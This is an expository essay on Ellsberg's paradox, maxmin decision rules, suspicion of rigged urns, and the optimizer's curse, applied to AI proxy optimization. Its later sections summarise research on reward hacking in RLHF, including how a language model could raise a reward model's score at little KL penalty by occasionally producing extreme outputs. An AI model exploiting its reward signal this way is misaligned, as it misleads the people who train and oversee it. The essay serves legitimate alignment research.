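# Optimization pressure as a self-generated adversary: does it justify ambiguity-averse caution?

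## Ellsberg's urn, the maxmin rule and the argument in outline

In decision theory, *ambiguity* is uncertainty in which the chances are unknown. A bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of unknown composition is ambiguous, while a bet on a fair coin is risky but not ambiguous. Many people dislike ambiguous bets and will accept slightly worse odds to avoid them. Decision theorists have argued for decades about whether this is sensible, because the standard theory of rational choice rules it out. Hardly anyone objects to such caution when the person offering the bet may have rigged the urn.

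A newer argument extends that special case to optimizers, systems that search many options for the one that scores best on some measure. When the measure is imperfect, a hard search tends to end on an option that scores higher than it should, much as if somebody had planted it. If that is close enough to rigging, a powerful AI system has a reason for worst-case caution that an ordinary person facing an ordinary urn lacks, even though nobody is plotting against the system.

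### The three-colour urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked readers to imagine an urn holding 90 balls. Thirty are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, in a proportion the reader does not know. Someone will draw one ball at random, and the reader has two choices to make:

- $100 if the ball is red, or $100 if it is black?
- $100 if the ball is red or yellow, or $100 if it is black or yellow?

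The most common answers are red in the first choice and black-or-yellow in the second. Both bets have a known chance of winning, one third for red and two thirds for black-or-yellow. The chance could be anywhere from zero to two thirds for black, and anywhere from one third to one for red-or-yellow.

Each answer looks reasonable alone. Together they fit no set of probabilities. Write b for the chooser's probability of black, so that yellow has probability 2/3 − b:

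- Preferring red to black requires 1/3 > b.
- Preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow requires 2/3 > 1/3 + (2/3 − b), which simplifies to b > 1/3.
- No number is both below and above 1/3.

The contradiction remains even if someone doubts that the probability of red is one-third. As Ellsberg pointed out, both bets in the second choice pay on yellow, so its probability cancels. The second choice therefore implies that black is more likely than red, which is the opposite of what the first choice implied.

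This is a problem for *expected utility*, the standard measure of how good a gamble is. Utility is a number for how much the chooser values an outcome, and a gamble's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The statistician Leonard Savage had shown that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility with a single set of probabilities. Under one of these axioms, the sure-thing principle, the chooser ignores any circumstance in which both options pay the same. In each of Ellsberg's two choices, both options pay the same if the ball is yellow. The two choices are identical once that case is ignored, yet most people answer them differently.

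Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain the pattern. Every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so we can set the utility of $100 at 1 and of nothing at 0, which makes a bet's expected utility equal to its probability of winning. Two expected-utility maximizers who agreed on the urn's probabilities would therefore rank the four bets the same way, even if one was much more risk-averse than the other.

What the pattern does show is *ambiguity aversion*: preferring bets with known chances to bets with unknown chances, whichever side of the bet is on offer. The last clause is important. Someone who simply believes that black balls are scarce will prefer red to black, but will then also prefer red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow, and has no quarrel with Savage. The ambiguity-averse person avoids the bet on black and also avoids the bet against it. (This definition is serviceable for the urn. Machina and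 Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, warn that economists have no unanimous definition of ambiguity aversion, or even of ambiguity.)

Ellsberg's evidence for ambiguity aversion was limited to thought experiments and informal polling, but Machina and Siniscalchi review many laboratory studies that found it in students, business owners, actuaries and executives. In one of these studies, MacCrimmon and Larsson varied the share of red balls from 20% to 50%, and conflicts with the sure-thing principle peaked at 33%, where the known and unknown chances are most evenly matched. By contrast, in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012) expected to find substantial ambiguity aversion but found it only as a secondary effect. They used decks of coloured cards and adjusted the share of red until each subject was close to indifferent. The best predictor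 of subjects' choices was the old rule of treating two colours as equally likely when there is no reason to favour either.

The aversion could be common and still be irrational. Ellsberg declined to say whether it was, but he thought it significant that many people kept to their choices after seeing the conflict with the axioms. He reported that Savage was one of them.

### The maxmin rule

If ambiguity-averse people are not maximizing expected utility with one set of probabilities, what might they be doing? They cannot be comparing only worst outcomes, because the worst outcome of all four bets is $0 and they would be indifferent between them.

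The usual answer looks at the worst *probabilities* instead. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggested that a person with too little information to settle on one probability distribution keeps a whole set of them in play, and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. The *maxmin rule* is then to choose the act whose expected utility is highest under the least favourable distribution in the set. In symbols, the value of an act f is

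V(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(s) · u(f(s))

where s runs over the possible states of the world (here, the colour drawn), f(s) is what the act pays in state s, u is utility, and C is the *uncertainty set*, the collection of distributions over which the rule takes the worst.

For the urn, the widest reasonable C contains every distribution that gives red 1/3 and splits the remaining 2/3 between black and yellow in any way. The bet on red is worth 1/3 under all of them. The bet on black is worth 0 in the worst case, when the urn holds no black balls. The bet on red-or-yellow is worth 1/3 in the worst case, when all 60 unknown balls are black. Black-or-yellow is worth 2/3 whatever the mix. The maxmin rule therefore picks red over black and black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow, which is the common pattern of choices.

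| Bet pays $100 on | Chance of winning | Expected utility if black and yellow are equally likely | Maxmin value | Ellsberg's mixed rule (below) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | 0 to 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/12 |
| red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The maxmin rule avoids the contradiction by evaluating each bet against a different urn. It values the bet on black as if the urn held no black balls, and the bet on red-or-yellow as if it held 60 black balls. A real urn could fit both valuations only if someone filled it after learning which bet the chooser had taken. This is why rigging keeps coming up in discussions of the rule.

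Using the widest possible set is very pessimistic. It gives red-or-yellow the same value as red alone, although red-or-yellow wins whenever red does and on yellow as well. A smaller set can produce the same choices with much milder pessimism. If the chooser is sure that there are between 20 and 40 black balls, the bet on black is worth 20/90 at worst, against 30/90 for red, and red-or-yellow is worth 50/90 at worst, against 60/90 for black-or-yellow. If the set contains only one distribution, the maxmin rule reduces to ordinary expected utility. The choices therefore depend heavily on which distributions are in the set, and the rule doesn't specify which to include.

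Ellsberg himself had proposed a less extreme rule, because he thought that a person who looked only at the worst case would throw away whatever evidence there was. His rule takes a weighted average of the expected utility under the person's best estimate and the lowest expected utility under any distribution that still seems reasonable. The weight on the best estimate represents the person's confidence in it. The last column of the table uses a weight of one quarter, with black and yellow equally likely as the best estimate. With a weight of three quarters, the value of the bet on black rises to 1/4 and that of the bet on red-or-yellow to 7/12, so the common pattern survives by a smaller margin. Ellsberg also noticed that such a rule favours familiar practices, whose risks people know, over innovations.

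Gilboa and Schmeidler identified the requirement of expected utility that a maxmin chooser relaxes. Expected utility requires that if you prefer one act to another, you still prefer it after mixing both with the same third act, for instance by a coin toss. They kept this requirement only for mixing with a constant act, one that pays the same in every state, and added an axiom that permits a preference for hedging. The urn shows why a maxmin chooser might hedge. A bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a maxmin value of 0. If a fair coin decides which of the two you hold, any ball that is not red wins with probability one half, so the chance of winning is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, whatever the urn contains. A maxmin chooser therefore prefers the coin toss to either bet, whereas an expected-utility maximizer never prefers a coin toss between two equally good bets to the bets themselves.

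### Proxies and their errors

The other half of the argument concerns measurement. When people care about something that is hard to measure, they often pursue a stand-in. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) notes that we care about education but measure test scores, and care about health but measure step counts.

Suppose a man wants to be healthier and adopts whichever daily routine records the most steps on his step counter. His health is the *true value*, what he cares about. His step count is the *proxy*, the measurable stand-in that he optimizes. A routine's *proxy error* is its proxy score minus its true value, so it is positive when the proxy overstates the routine's value. To put both on the same scale, we can count every thousand steps as one point of health. Walking to work scores 8 points, and if it really is worth 8, its proxy error is zero. Clipping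 the counter to the dog scores 30 and is worth perhaps 1, for an error of +29.

*Optimization pressure* is how strongly the choice concentrates on high-scoring options. One simple measure is the number of options searched. If the man compares three routes to the office, the pressure is light and he will probably end up with a decent walk. If he considers every conceivable way of making the counter tick, he will eventually think of using the dog.

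Finally, a *base distribution* is a reference distribution over actions on which the proxy is known to be fairly accurate on average. Here it could be the routines that people ordinarily follow. If one ordinary routine in ten thousand involves a dog, its 29-point error adds only about 0.003 points to the average error. The step count can therefore be a good guide to how healthy people's habits are while being very wrong about the routine with the most steps.

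### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Caution about ambiguous bets is rational if the urn may be rigged against the chooser.
2. Hard selection on a proxy makes the proxy's errors unfavourable to the selector.
3. This is enough like rigging for premise 1 to carry over.
4. Strong AI optimizers are in this position, and human bettors are not.
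5. So maxmin reasoning is justified for the AI and not for the human.

Premise 1 is the least disputed, at least as a claim about caution. Whether it supports the maxmin rule is less clear. Ellsberg treated the possibility of a rigged urn as further information a person could use to weigh the possible compositions. Someone who weighs them this way and then maximizes expected utility will turn down suspicious bets without being ambiguity-averse.

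Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for premise 2 in *Goodhart's Curse*. He says that an agent that neutrally optimizes a proxy, with no ill will, will tend to find the places where the proxy exceeds true value, and will find more of them as its search widens. He grants that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions under which this happens. Neth points out that sometimes a single option maximizes both the proxy and true value, in which case optimizing the proxy does no harm. A post titled *The reverse Goodhart problem* raises a more awkward puzzle. Given a proxy U and a true value V, define a second value function V′ = 2U − V. Wherever U overrates V by 5 points, it underrates V′ by 5 points. The proxy is the same in both cases, so the expectation that its errors will hurt us has to rest on something we know about human values in particular.

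Premise 3 is an analogy, and people dispute how far it holds. Abram Demski, in *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment*, models a badly specified utility function as the work of an adversary with a limited power to deceive, and notes that under this assumption it is better to randomize somewhat than to always take the top-scoring action. A commenter doubts that this helps, since describing the right class of adversaries may be no easier than describing the right class of utility functions to be uncertain over. Demski leaves open the general question of when worst-case reasoning should replace averaging.

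The contrast in premise 4 can be challenged from both sides. People optimize proxies such as test scores and step counts, sometimes very hard, so some human choosers look much like the AI in the argument. An AI system that compares only a few ordinary options looks more like the human bettor.

Even people who accept much of the argument dispute its final step. A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty by a single probability distribution and updates it on evidence, can reply that an AI system should put probabilities on the proxy's errors and go on maximizing expected utility. Demski answers in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that the usual guarantees for this approach need *realizability*, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses to which the Bayesian gives weight. The conclusion's claim about people has a separate weakness. Premise 4 removes rigging as a reason for human ambiguity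 aversion, but Ellsberg defended his own choices on a different ground, which was how little he trusted his best estimate of what was in the urn.

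## Why caution is rational when the urn may be rigged

Premise 1 needs no new theory of choice. Suppose someone maximizes expected utility with ordinary probabilities and suspects that the person filling Ellsberg's urn wants to avoid paying out $100. Savage's axioms allow this suspicion because they permit any belief about the filler. The common pattern of choices follows from it in a few lines, as long as the filler can act late enough, and this timing matters more than how strong the suspicion is.

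### What a little suspicion does

Let p be the chooser's probability that the filler cheats by leaving out whichever colour would pay. If the filler is honest, the chooser has no reason to expect more black balls than yellow, so she expects 30 of each.

In the first choice, red against black, a cheat puts in no black balls:

- Red wins with chance 1/3, whoever fills the urn.
- Black wins with chance (1 − p) × 1/3 + p × 0 = (1 − p)/3.

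In the second choice, red-or-yellow against black-or-yellow, a cheat leaves out yellow and makes all 60 unknown balls black:

- Black-or-yellow wins with chance 2/3, whoever fills the urn.
- Red-or-yellow wins with chance (1 − p) × 2/3 + p × 1/3 = 2/3 − p/3.

If the urn is rigged against the bettor with probability p, the chance of winning each ambiguous bet falls by p/3 and the chance of winning the known bets stays the same, so any p above zero produces Ellsberg's choices. If p is 0.1, black wins 30% of the time against 33.3% for red, and red-or-yellow wins 63.3% of the time against 66.7% for black-or-yellow. With a $100 prize, the expected payout of each ambiguous bet falls by $3.33.

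That the chooser prefers red at any p above zero is a weaker result than it sounds, because the bets tie exactly when the filler is honest, and any difference breaks a tie. At p = 0.001 she prefers red to black by only about three cents. How much she will give up to avoid the ambiguous bet depends on p. If we replace some of the red balls with balls of unknown colour, at p = 0.1 she still bets on red when 28 red balls are left, and switches to black at 27.

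The statistician Kadane (1992) gave an explanation of this kind in *Healthy scepticism as an expected-utility explanation*. He admires expected utility and would apply it to every choice under uncertainty. He regarded Ellsberg's example as a real threat because it seems to show reasonable people rejecting the theory on reflection. He answers that expected utility is calculated from the chooser's own beliefs, and the paradox goes away if those beliefs give any positive probability to strategic behaviour by the person making the offers.

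He extends the point to the Allais paradox, an older puzzle in which people depart from expected utility even though they have been told all the chances. A stated chance is only as reliable as the person stating it, and a sure payment involves no draw that could be rigged. This kind of suspicion can therefore arise even when the chances are stated, though an urn of unknown composition gives a cheat more opportunity.

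The result also assumes that nobody is rigging the urn in the chooser's favour. Let g be the probability that the filler is a friend who makes all 60 unknown balls the colour that pays. Black then wins with probability (1 − p + g)/3, and red-or-yellow with probability 2/3 − (p − g)/3, so Ellsberg's choices now require p to be greater than g. If the chooser thinks a friend is more likely than a cheat, she should take both ambiguous bets. Putting p well above g is reasonable when a stranger offers the bet and has to pay the winnings, but that judgment about strangers and money doesn't follow from the axioms.

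### One urn for both choices

So far the cheat has left out black in one choice and yellow in the other. Now suppose that someone fills a single urn for both choices before anyone knows which bets will be on offer. Let B and Y be the numbers of black and yellow balls that the chooser expects, so B + Y = 60. Preferring red to black requires B to be below 30, and preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow requires Y to be below 30. Any belief that puts one of them below 30 puts the other above it, so the two choices conflict just as they did without any suspicion. This is true even if she believes that the filler hates her, hates black, or has put in 60 yellow balls.

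*Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games* (Dominiak and Duersch, 2015) models a game in which the filler knows that the chooser will make both choices and wants to pay out as little as possible over the two. There is one urn, with a separate draw for each choice. The economist Hans Schneeweiss had already treated the task as a zero-sum game in 1968. Extra yellow balls would make red and then red-or-yellow the chooser's best bets, while extra black balls would favor black and then black-or-yellow. The filler therefore splits the 60 balls evenly between the two colors, so that the chooser can't gain from an imbalance.

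A malicious filler with one urn to fill ends up producing the fairest urn possible, an even split. Against an even split, every combination of bets wins one prize on average, so Ellsberg's pair is as good as any other. A chooser who picks it breaks no axiom, but she has no reason to strictly prefer it.

Dominiak and Duersch point out that the maxmin rule instead treats the task as two separate games against a malevolent nature, one for each choice.

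### Who moves when

Suspicion justifies both choices only if the contents of the urn are correlated with something about the bets. The blog post *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* describes two ways this can happen. The contents may be correlated with which bets are offered, or with which bet the chooser takes.

The first way requires a new urn for each choice. Someone sees that the menu is "red or black" and fills an urn with few black balls, then sees "red-or-yellow or black-or-yellow" and fills another with few yellow balls, so the menu is evidence of what the urn contains. A commenter on *The Savage theorem and the Ellsberg paradox* argues that, with green balls in place of black, being asked "red or green?" should lower the number of green balls you expect if you know that the experimenter is out to exploit you. Ellsberg was close to this in 1961, when his list of questions for a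 suspicious subject included what other bets the experimenter is going to offer.

The offer of a bet can be evidence of poor odds even if nobody has tampered with the urn, because the person offering it may have looked inside. Suppose every number of black balls from 0 to 60 is equally likely, and an offerer who has looked always proposes betting on the scarcer colour, which has about 15 balls on average. If the chooser thinks there is a 20% chance that the offerer has looked, she expects 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 15 = 27 balls of the proposed colour. She would also expect 27 if she thought there was a 10% chance that the urn had been rigged to contain none of that colour.

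Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) use this kind of reasoning in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, in one of their three arguments against ambiguity models. They say that avoiding bets with unknown chances is rational when the other side may know the chances better or be able to change them, and a mistake when neither is possible. They cite the game theorist Roger Myerson, who noted that people usually offer bets only when they have some special information or belief. Offers made without either are so unusual that people may respond as if they were the usual kind.

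Second, the filler can wait until the chooser has picked a bet. This breaks *state-act independence*, the assumption that the facts a bet depends on do not vary with the bet chosen. Savage's theory needs something like this assumption, because the chooser assigns probabilities to the colours once and then uses them to value every bet. If the filler reacts only to the menu, the assumption still holds within each choice, since the urn is already full when the chooser decides. But the chooser can no longer use one set of probabilities for the colours in both choices.

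Under the sure-thing principle, the chooser should ignore yellow in the second choice because both bets pay on it. That is good advice only if yellow is equally likely whichever bet she takes. If a cheat will remove the yellow balls when she picks red-or-yellow, and has no reason to when she picks black-or-yellow, her choice changes the chance of drawing yellow, so she should take yellow into account.

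The chooser looked irrational only because we described the problem in terms of colours. We can instead describe her uncertainty as being about whether the filler is honest or a cheat. With an honest filler, black wins a third of the time and red-or-yellow wins two thirds of the time. With a cheat, black never wins and red-or-yellow wins a third of the time. A single probability, p, for whether the filler is honest now accounts for both of her choices, and she satisfies Savage's axioms.

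The table lists the cases. Its last column gives the chance of winning if a fair coin decides whether to bet on black or yellow.

| When the filler acts | Can suspicion justify both of Ellsberg's choices? | Chance of winning with a coin toss between black and yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows the menu, with one urn for both choices | No, because B + Y = 60 | 1/3 |
| After seeing the menu, with a new urn for each choice | Yes, if p > 0 | 1/3 |
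| After the choice, but before the coin lands | Yes, if p > 0 | 1/3 |
| After the coin lands | Yes, if p > 0 | (1 − p)/3 |

The middle two rows differ if the menu contains both black and yellow. A filler who acts before the choice cannot make both colours scarce, so at least one of them has a 1/3 chance or better of winning, although the chooser may not know which. A filler who acts after the choice can remove whichever colour the chooser picked.

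Ozdenoren and Peck (2008), in *Ambiguity aversion, games against nature, and dynamic consistency*, study several games in which the chooser learns something partway through and then chooses again. The games differ in when the malevolent nature moves. According to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, the right rule for updating on new information depends on which game is being played. For instance, a chooser who thinks that nature may interfere at more than one point has good reason to expect that she will later depart from her current plan.

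Ellsberg tried to rule out such suspicion. In a passage of his doctoral thesis that Dominiak and Duersch quote, he asks readers to imagine being convinced that the person offering the gambles knows no more about the urn than they do, so that the offers carry no information. Dominiak and Duersch know of no experiment that fully meets this condition. But a reader of a thought experiment can stipulate it, and some readers keep their choices anyway. *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* is by one such reader, who reports having no opponent in mind. Suspicion shows that the choices can be rational, but it doesn't explain why someone would stick to them after ruling out foul play.

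### Raiffa's coin

The last column of the table comes from an argument that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa made in 1961. Tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow gives a known 1/3 chance of winning whatever the urn holds, which is as good as betting on red. This hedge appeals to a maxmin chooser. Raiffa concluded that nobody who can toss a coin should pay extra for known chances. Ellsberg answered in a footnote that he never invites his subjects to choose a colour freely, and agreed that if he did, they could toss a coin and might then choose differently. In the first choice of the three-colour task, the chooser can't bet on yellow, so the toss doesn't help her.

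Raiffa had a second version that uses only the bets in the task. Let a coin decide which of the two choices counts, and compare two packages:

- Red if the coin lands heads, black-or-yellow if it lands tails. This wins with chance 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/2.
- Black if heads, red-or-yellow if tails. If the urn holds b black balls, this wins with chance 1/2 × b/90 + 1/2 × (90 − b)/90 = 1/2.

The first package consists of the popular answers and the second of the unpopular ones, yet both give an even chance whatever the urn holds. Raiffa took this as a reason to give up the popular answers. Ellsberg replied in his thesis that the packages either changed the problem or failed to move him. (An experiment that pays for one randomly selected answer in effect hands its subjects these packages. According to *Randomize at your own Risk*, about half of ambiguity-averse subjects treat their answers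 as a single problem in this way.)

Both versions assume that the urn is full before the coin lands. If the filler can wait for the toss, the coin no longer protects the bettor. Suppose the coin picks black and the filler then puts in no black balls. The bet wins with chance (1 − p)/3, the same as a plain bet on black. The second package falls to the average of (1 − p)/3 and 2/3 − p/3, which is 1/2 − p/3, or 46.7% when p is 0.1. The first package still wins half the time, so the popular answers are better against this filler.

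Randomizing therefore protects only against an opponent who must commit before the toss. Before relying on a coin, a suspicious expected-utility maximizer needs to know whether anyone can tamper with the urn after the toss. If nobody can, she is content to keep the bet on black that the coin gave her, because she learned nothing about the urn from the toss. A maxmin chooser who re-evaluates the same bet after the toss values it at zero again.

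### An agent for whom nature always moves last

Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, illustrates the extreme version of the last-mover case with a character called Paranoid Perry. Perry is a Bayesian who maximizes expected utility and is certain that nature settles every ambiguity after Perry has chosen, always in the worst way.

In Soares's example, a coin's chance of heads lies somewhere between 40% and 60%. A bet on either heads or tails costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 if it wins. Someone who treats heads and tails as equally likely expects to gain 5 cents on either bet. Perry expects nature to answer a bet on heads with a coin that lands heads 40% of the time, for an expected loss of $0.50 − 0.4 × $1.10, or 6 cents. The same is true of tails, so Perry refuses either bet alone. But Perry happily buys the two together, because they cost $1.00 and pay $1.10 however the coin lands.

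A maxmin chooser would do the same, because the maxmin rule values an act at its lowest expected utility over the uncertainty set, which is what Perry expects to get if nature picks from the set after seeing the act. Soares concludes that a Bayesian can have a maxmin chooser's preferences, provided the Bayesian holds some very odd beliefs, such as Perry's belief that nature can choose a coin's weighting even after someone has tossed it.

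Perry is the chooser from the start of this section with p set to 1. Lower values of p also correspond to rules that decision theorists have proposed. At any p, an ambiguous bet is worth 1 − p times its value under the best estimate plus p times its value in the worst case, which is the formula for Ellsberg's mixed rule with a weight of 1 − p on the best estimate. It is also the value that a maxmin chooser with a smaller uncertainty set would give:

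| Suspicion p | Value of black | Value of red-or-yellow | Maxmin chooser with the same values expects this many black balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | exactly 30 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.63 | between 27 and 33 |
| 1/3 | 2/9 | 5/9 | between 20 and 40 |
| 3/4 | 1/12 | 5/12 | between 7.5 and 52.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | between 0 and 60 |

So Ellsberg's illustration, with a weight of one quarter on the best estimate, fits an expected-utility maximizer who is 75% sure that the urn is rigged. An observer who saw only the two urn choices could not tell this person from someone following Ellsberg's rule.

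In other situations the two choosers behave differently. Suppose a stranger who had never heard of the bets filled the urn last year and sealed it. The suspicious chooser's p drops to zero, and she no longer cares which bet she gets. A maxmin chooser still doesn't know how many balls are black, so she still avoids the ambiguous bets. Or suppose the filler is paid more whenever the chooser wins. Dominiak and Duersch observe that in a game the malice comes from the filler's incentives, so changing the incentives changes the right play. In the maxmin model it comes from the chooser's preferences, so good news about the filler doesn't change her choices unless the modeller changes those preferences too.

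The rules also disagree about plainly attractive bets. Soares imagines a tennis match in which one player would beat the other 99 times in 100, but Perry doesn't know which. Perry can bet on either player with a bookie, and will win $2 if that player wins or lose $1 if not. A guess is right half the time, so the expected gain is 50 cents. Perry refuses, assuming that whichever player Perry picks will be the weaker one, in which case the bet loses 97 cents on average. Someone who gives this a probability p expects to gain (1 − p) × $0.50 − p × $0.97, so she accepts the bet if p is below about 34%.

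Her caution varies in degree, depending on the evidence about who could have interfered and when. Premise 1 is sound for her, and the choices it supports are the ones most people make when faced with Ellsberg's urn, but she reaches them by maximizing expected utility. To derive the maxmin rule itself from premise 1, someone would have to argue that p is close to 1, or that the chooser cannot assign p a value at all.

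## How choosing by a proxy selects the proxy's errors

In every rigged urn so far, somebody wanted the bettor to lose. Premise 2 holds that a hard search for the highest proxy score tends to end on an option the proxy overrates, even when nobody wants that result. When the errors are plain noise, this is close to a theorem, and the harm is usually mild. The worst outcomes come from errors that depend on what kind of option the search has reached, and proofs about those errors need stronger assumptions.

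### The optimizer's curse

Suppose someone scores several options, and each score is the option's true value plus an error. For each option the error averages zero, so no single score is biased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the score of the chosen option is biased all the same. Call the option with the highest score the winner, and the option with the highest true value the best option:

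- The winner's score is at least as high as the best option's score.
- The best option's score equals its true value on average, because its error averages zero.
- The best option's true value is at least as high as the winner's true value.

So, on average, the winner's score is at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher if a worse option ever wins. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent of one another. The second step works for the best option because which option is best doesn't depend on the errors. It fails for the winner because an option can win by having a large positive error.

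Take three options, each scored with an error whose standard deviation is 1. The overestimate depends on how far apart the true values are:

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance that the winner is the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. A mistake in their original simulation had made the curse look weaker, with an overestimate of 0.22 instead of 0.54 at a gap of 1. The overestimate is largest when all three options are equally good, and in that case it makes no difference which one is chosen.

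The proof requires each option's error to average zero given that option's true value. An average of zero across all options is not enough. For example, if the true values average zero and a proxy reports exactly half of each one, its errors also average zero. But the option that scores highest on the proxy has the most negative error, so it turns out better than the proxy indicated.

The puzzle in *The reverse Goodhart problem* turns on this difference. Its second value function, V′ = 2U − V, flips the sign of every error. Suppose U is V plus independent normal noise, with V and the noise equally spread around zero. Options worth 5 by V then score 5 on average, but options worth 5 by V′ score only 3. A proxy that is unbiased for V therefore systematically underrates whatever is good by V′. Premise 2 holds for proxies that behave like a noisy instrument, with errors added on top of the truth,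 and can fail for proxies that understate the best options. (A Bayesian can remove the curse by shrinking every estimate towards the average by the right amount.)

### Searching more options

To see how much the curse grows as the search widens, suppose the true value V and the error X of each option are independent draws from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Someone scores n options with the proxy U = V + X and takes the one with the highest score.

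Because the true value V and the error X have the same distribution, the expected value of each, given a score of U, is U/2. The score has standard deviation √2, so if m is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, the winner's expected score is √2 × m, and its expected true value and expected error are each m/√2.

| Options searched | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected error | Winner's expected true value | Expected true value of the best option |
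|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The average error over all options is zero in every row, so the winner's expected errors of 1.1, 2.3 and 3.4 come entirely from selection. With a noisier proxy, error makes up more of the winner's score. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, it makes up nine tenths of that score on average, and the best of 1,000 options has an expected true value of about 1.0 and an expected error of about 9.2.

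Selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for favourable noise, an effect called *regressional Goodhart*. The name comes from a taxonomy of the ways measures fail under selection. These are all versions of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call regressional Goodhart the most fundamental kind and say that every inexact measure is subject to it.

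It is also fairly benign, because the winner's true value rises at every step in the table. A chooser who has to pick one of these options should therefore search as many as possible, and goes wrong only by believing the score. If there is also an option known to be worth 3, the top scorer among 1,000 noisy options will look better, with an expected score of 4.6, but it is worth only 2.3 on average. Someone who prefers the known 3 is choosing sensibly, though to an observer they look much like someone avoiding an ambiguous bet.

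### How the tails of the error decide the outcome

The steady rise in true value depends on large errors being very rare. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and a *light tail* otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while financial returns are a familiar example of a heavy tail.

In the normal example, an option that scores 10 could have a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or a true value of 0 and an error of 10. The even split is about 72 billion times as likely, because one extremely rare event is much rarer than two moderately rare ones together. If the error instead has a heavy tail, such as Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose density eventually falls off as 1/x⁴, an ordinary option with a true value of 0 and an error of 10 is about 20,000 times as likely as the even split.

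| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With the heavy-tailed error, roughly one option in a thousand scores above 10 and one in a million scores above 100. Searching a million options instead of a thousand therefore leads to a far higher expected score but less expected true value. A limited search does help, because expected true value rises to about 1 at scores between 3 and 4 before it falls.

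Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results for an error that is independent of true value. They model selection as keeping only the options that score above a threshold, and then raise the threshold without limit:

- If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, and true value has no upper bound, expected true value grows without limit.
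- If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense) and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, expected true value returns to the average over all options.

They call the second outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The chooser ends up with an average option, as if there had been no selection, which is milder than the name may suggest. Because the noise is independent of true value, it can overwhelm the signal but cannot steer the search towards bad options.

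The same split appears in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of outputs, a *reward model* learns to predict which they prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce outputs the reward model scores highly. To limit the damage from the reward model's errors, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the original language model. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

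Kwa and colleagues showed that with heavy-tailed scores, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score at almost no penalty by occasionally producing extreme outputs. With the heavy-tailed distribution above, a model could raise its average score by at least 5 by producing outputs that score over 1,000 once in every 200 attempts, for a KL divergence of about 0.07. If it instead produces outputs that score over a million once in every 200,000 attempts, the average rises by at least as much and the divergence drops to about 0.00014. The rest of the time it behaves like the original model, so true value hardly changes. The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence both keep growing, in which case true value could still rise.

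Clipping the scores to a fixed range cuts off the tail, and this works when the clipped score still tracks what people want. But in their example, a stock-trading system with clipped profits would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

They examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. The larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. They also searched directly for high-scoring text. A chatbot that used the best text they found 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35, so this kind of hacking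 gains very little for the divergence it requires. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so there could still be a heavy tail at higher scores.

### When the errors are not independent

If reward models have light tails, and light-tailed errors are harmless, then hard optimization of a reward model should keep improving the outputs. Experiments had already shown otherwise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimized small reward models while a "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. As Kwa and colleagues report, performance on the true objective began to fall once the trained model had moved too far from the original. They think the likeliest explanation is that the errors were not independent of true value. (It is also possible that those reward models had heavy tails, or that a better search would find heavy tails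 in the open ones.)

Independence is a strong assumption because it requires a reward model to make errors of the same size and kind on truthful and manipulative answers. An expert judge may assess ordinary research proposals reliably but fail on one written to exploit the judge's blind spots. People usually come to trust a proxy based on ordinary cases, while an intensive search favours unusual ones.

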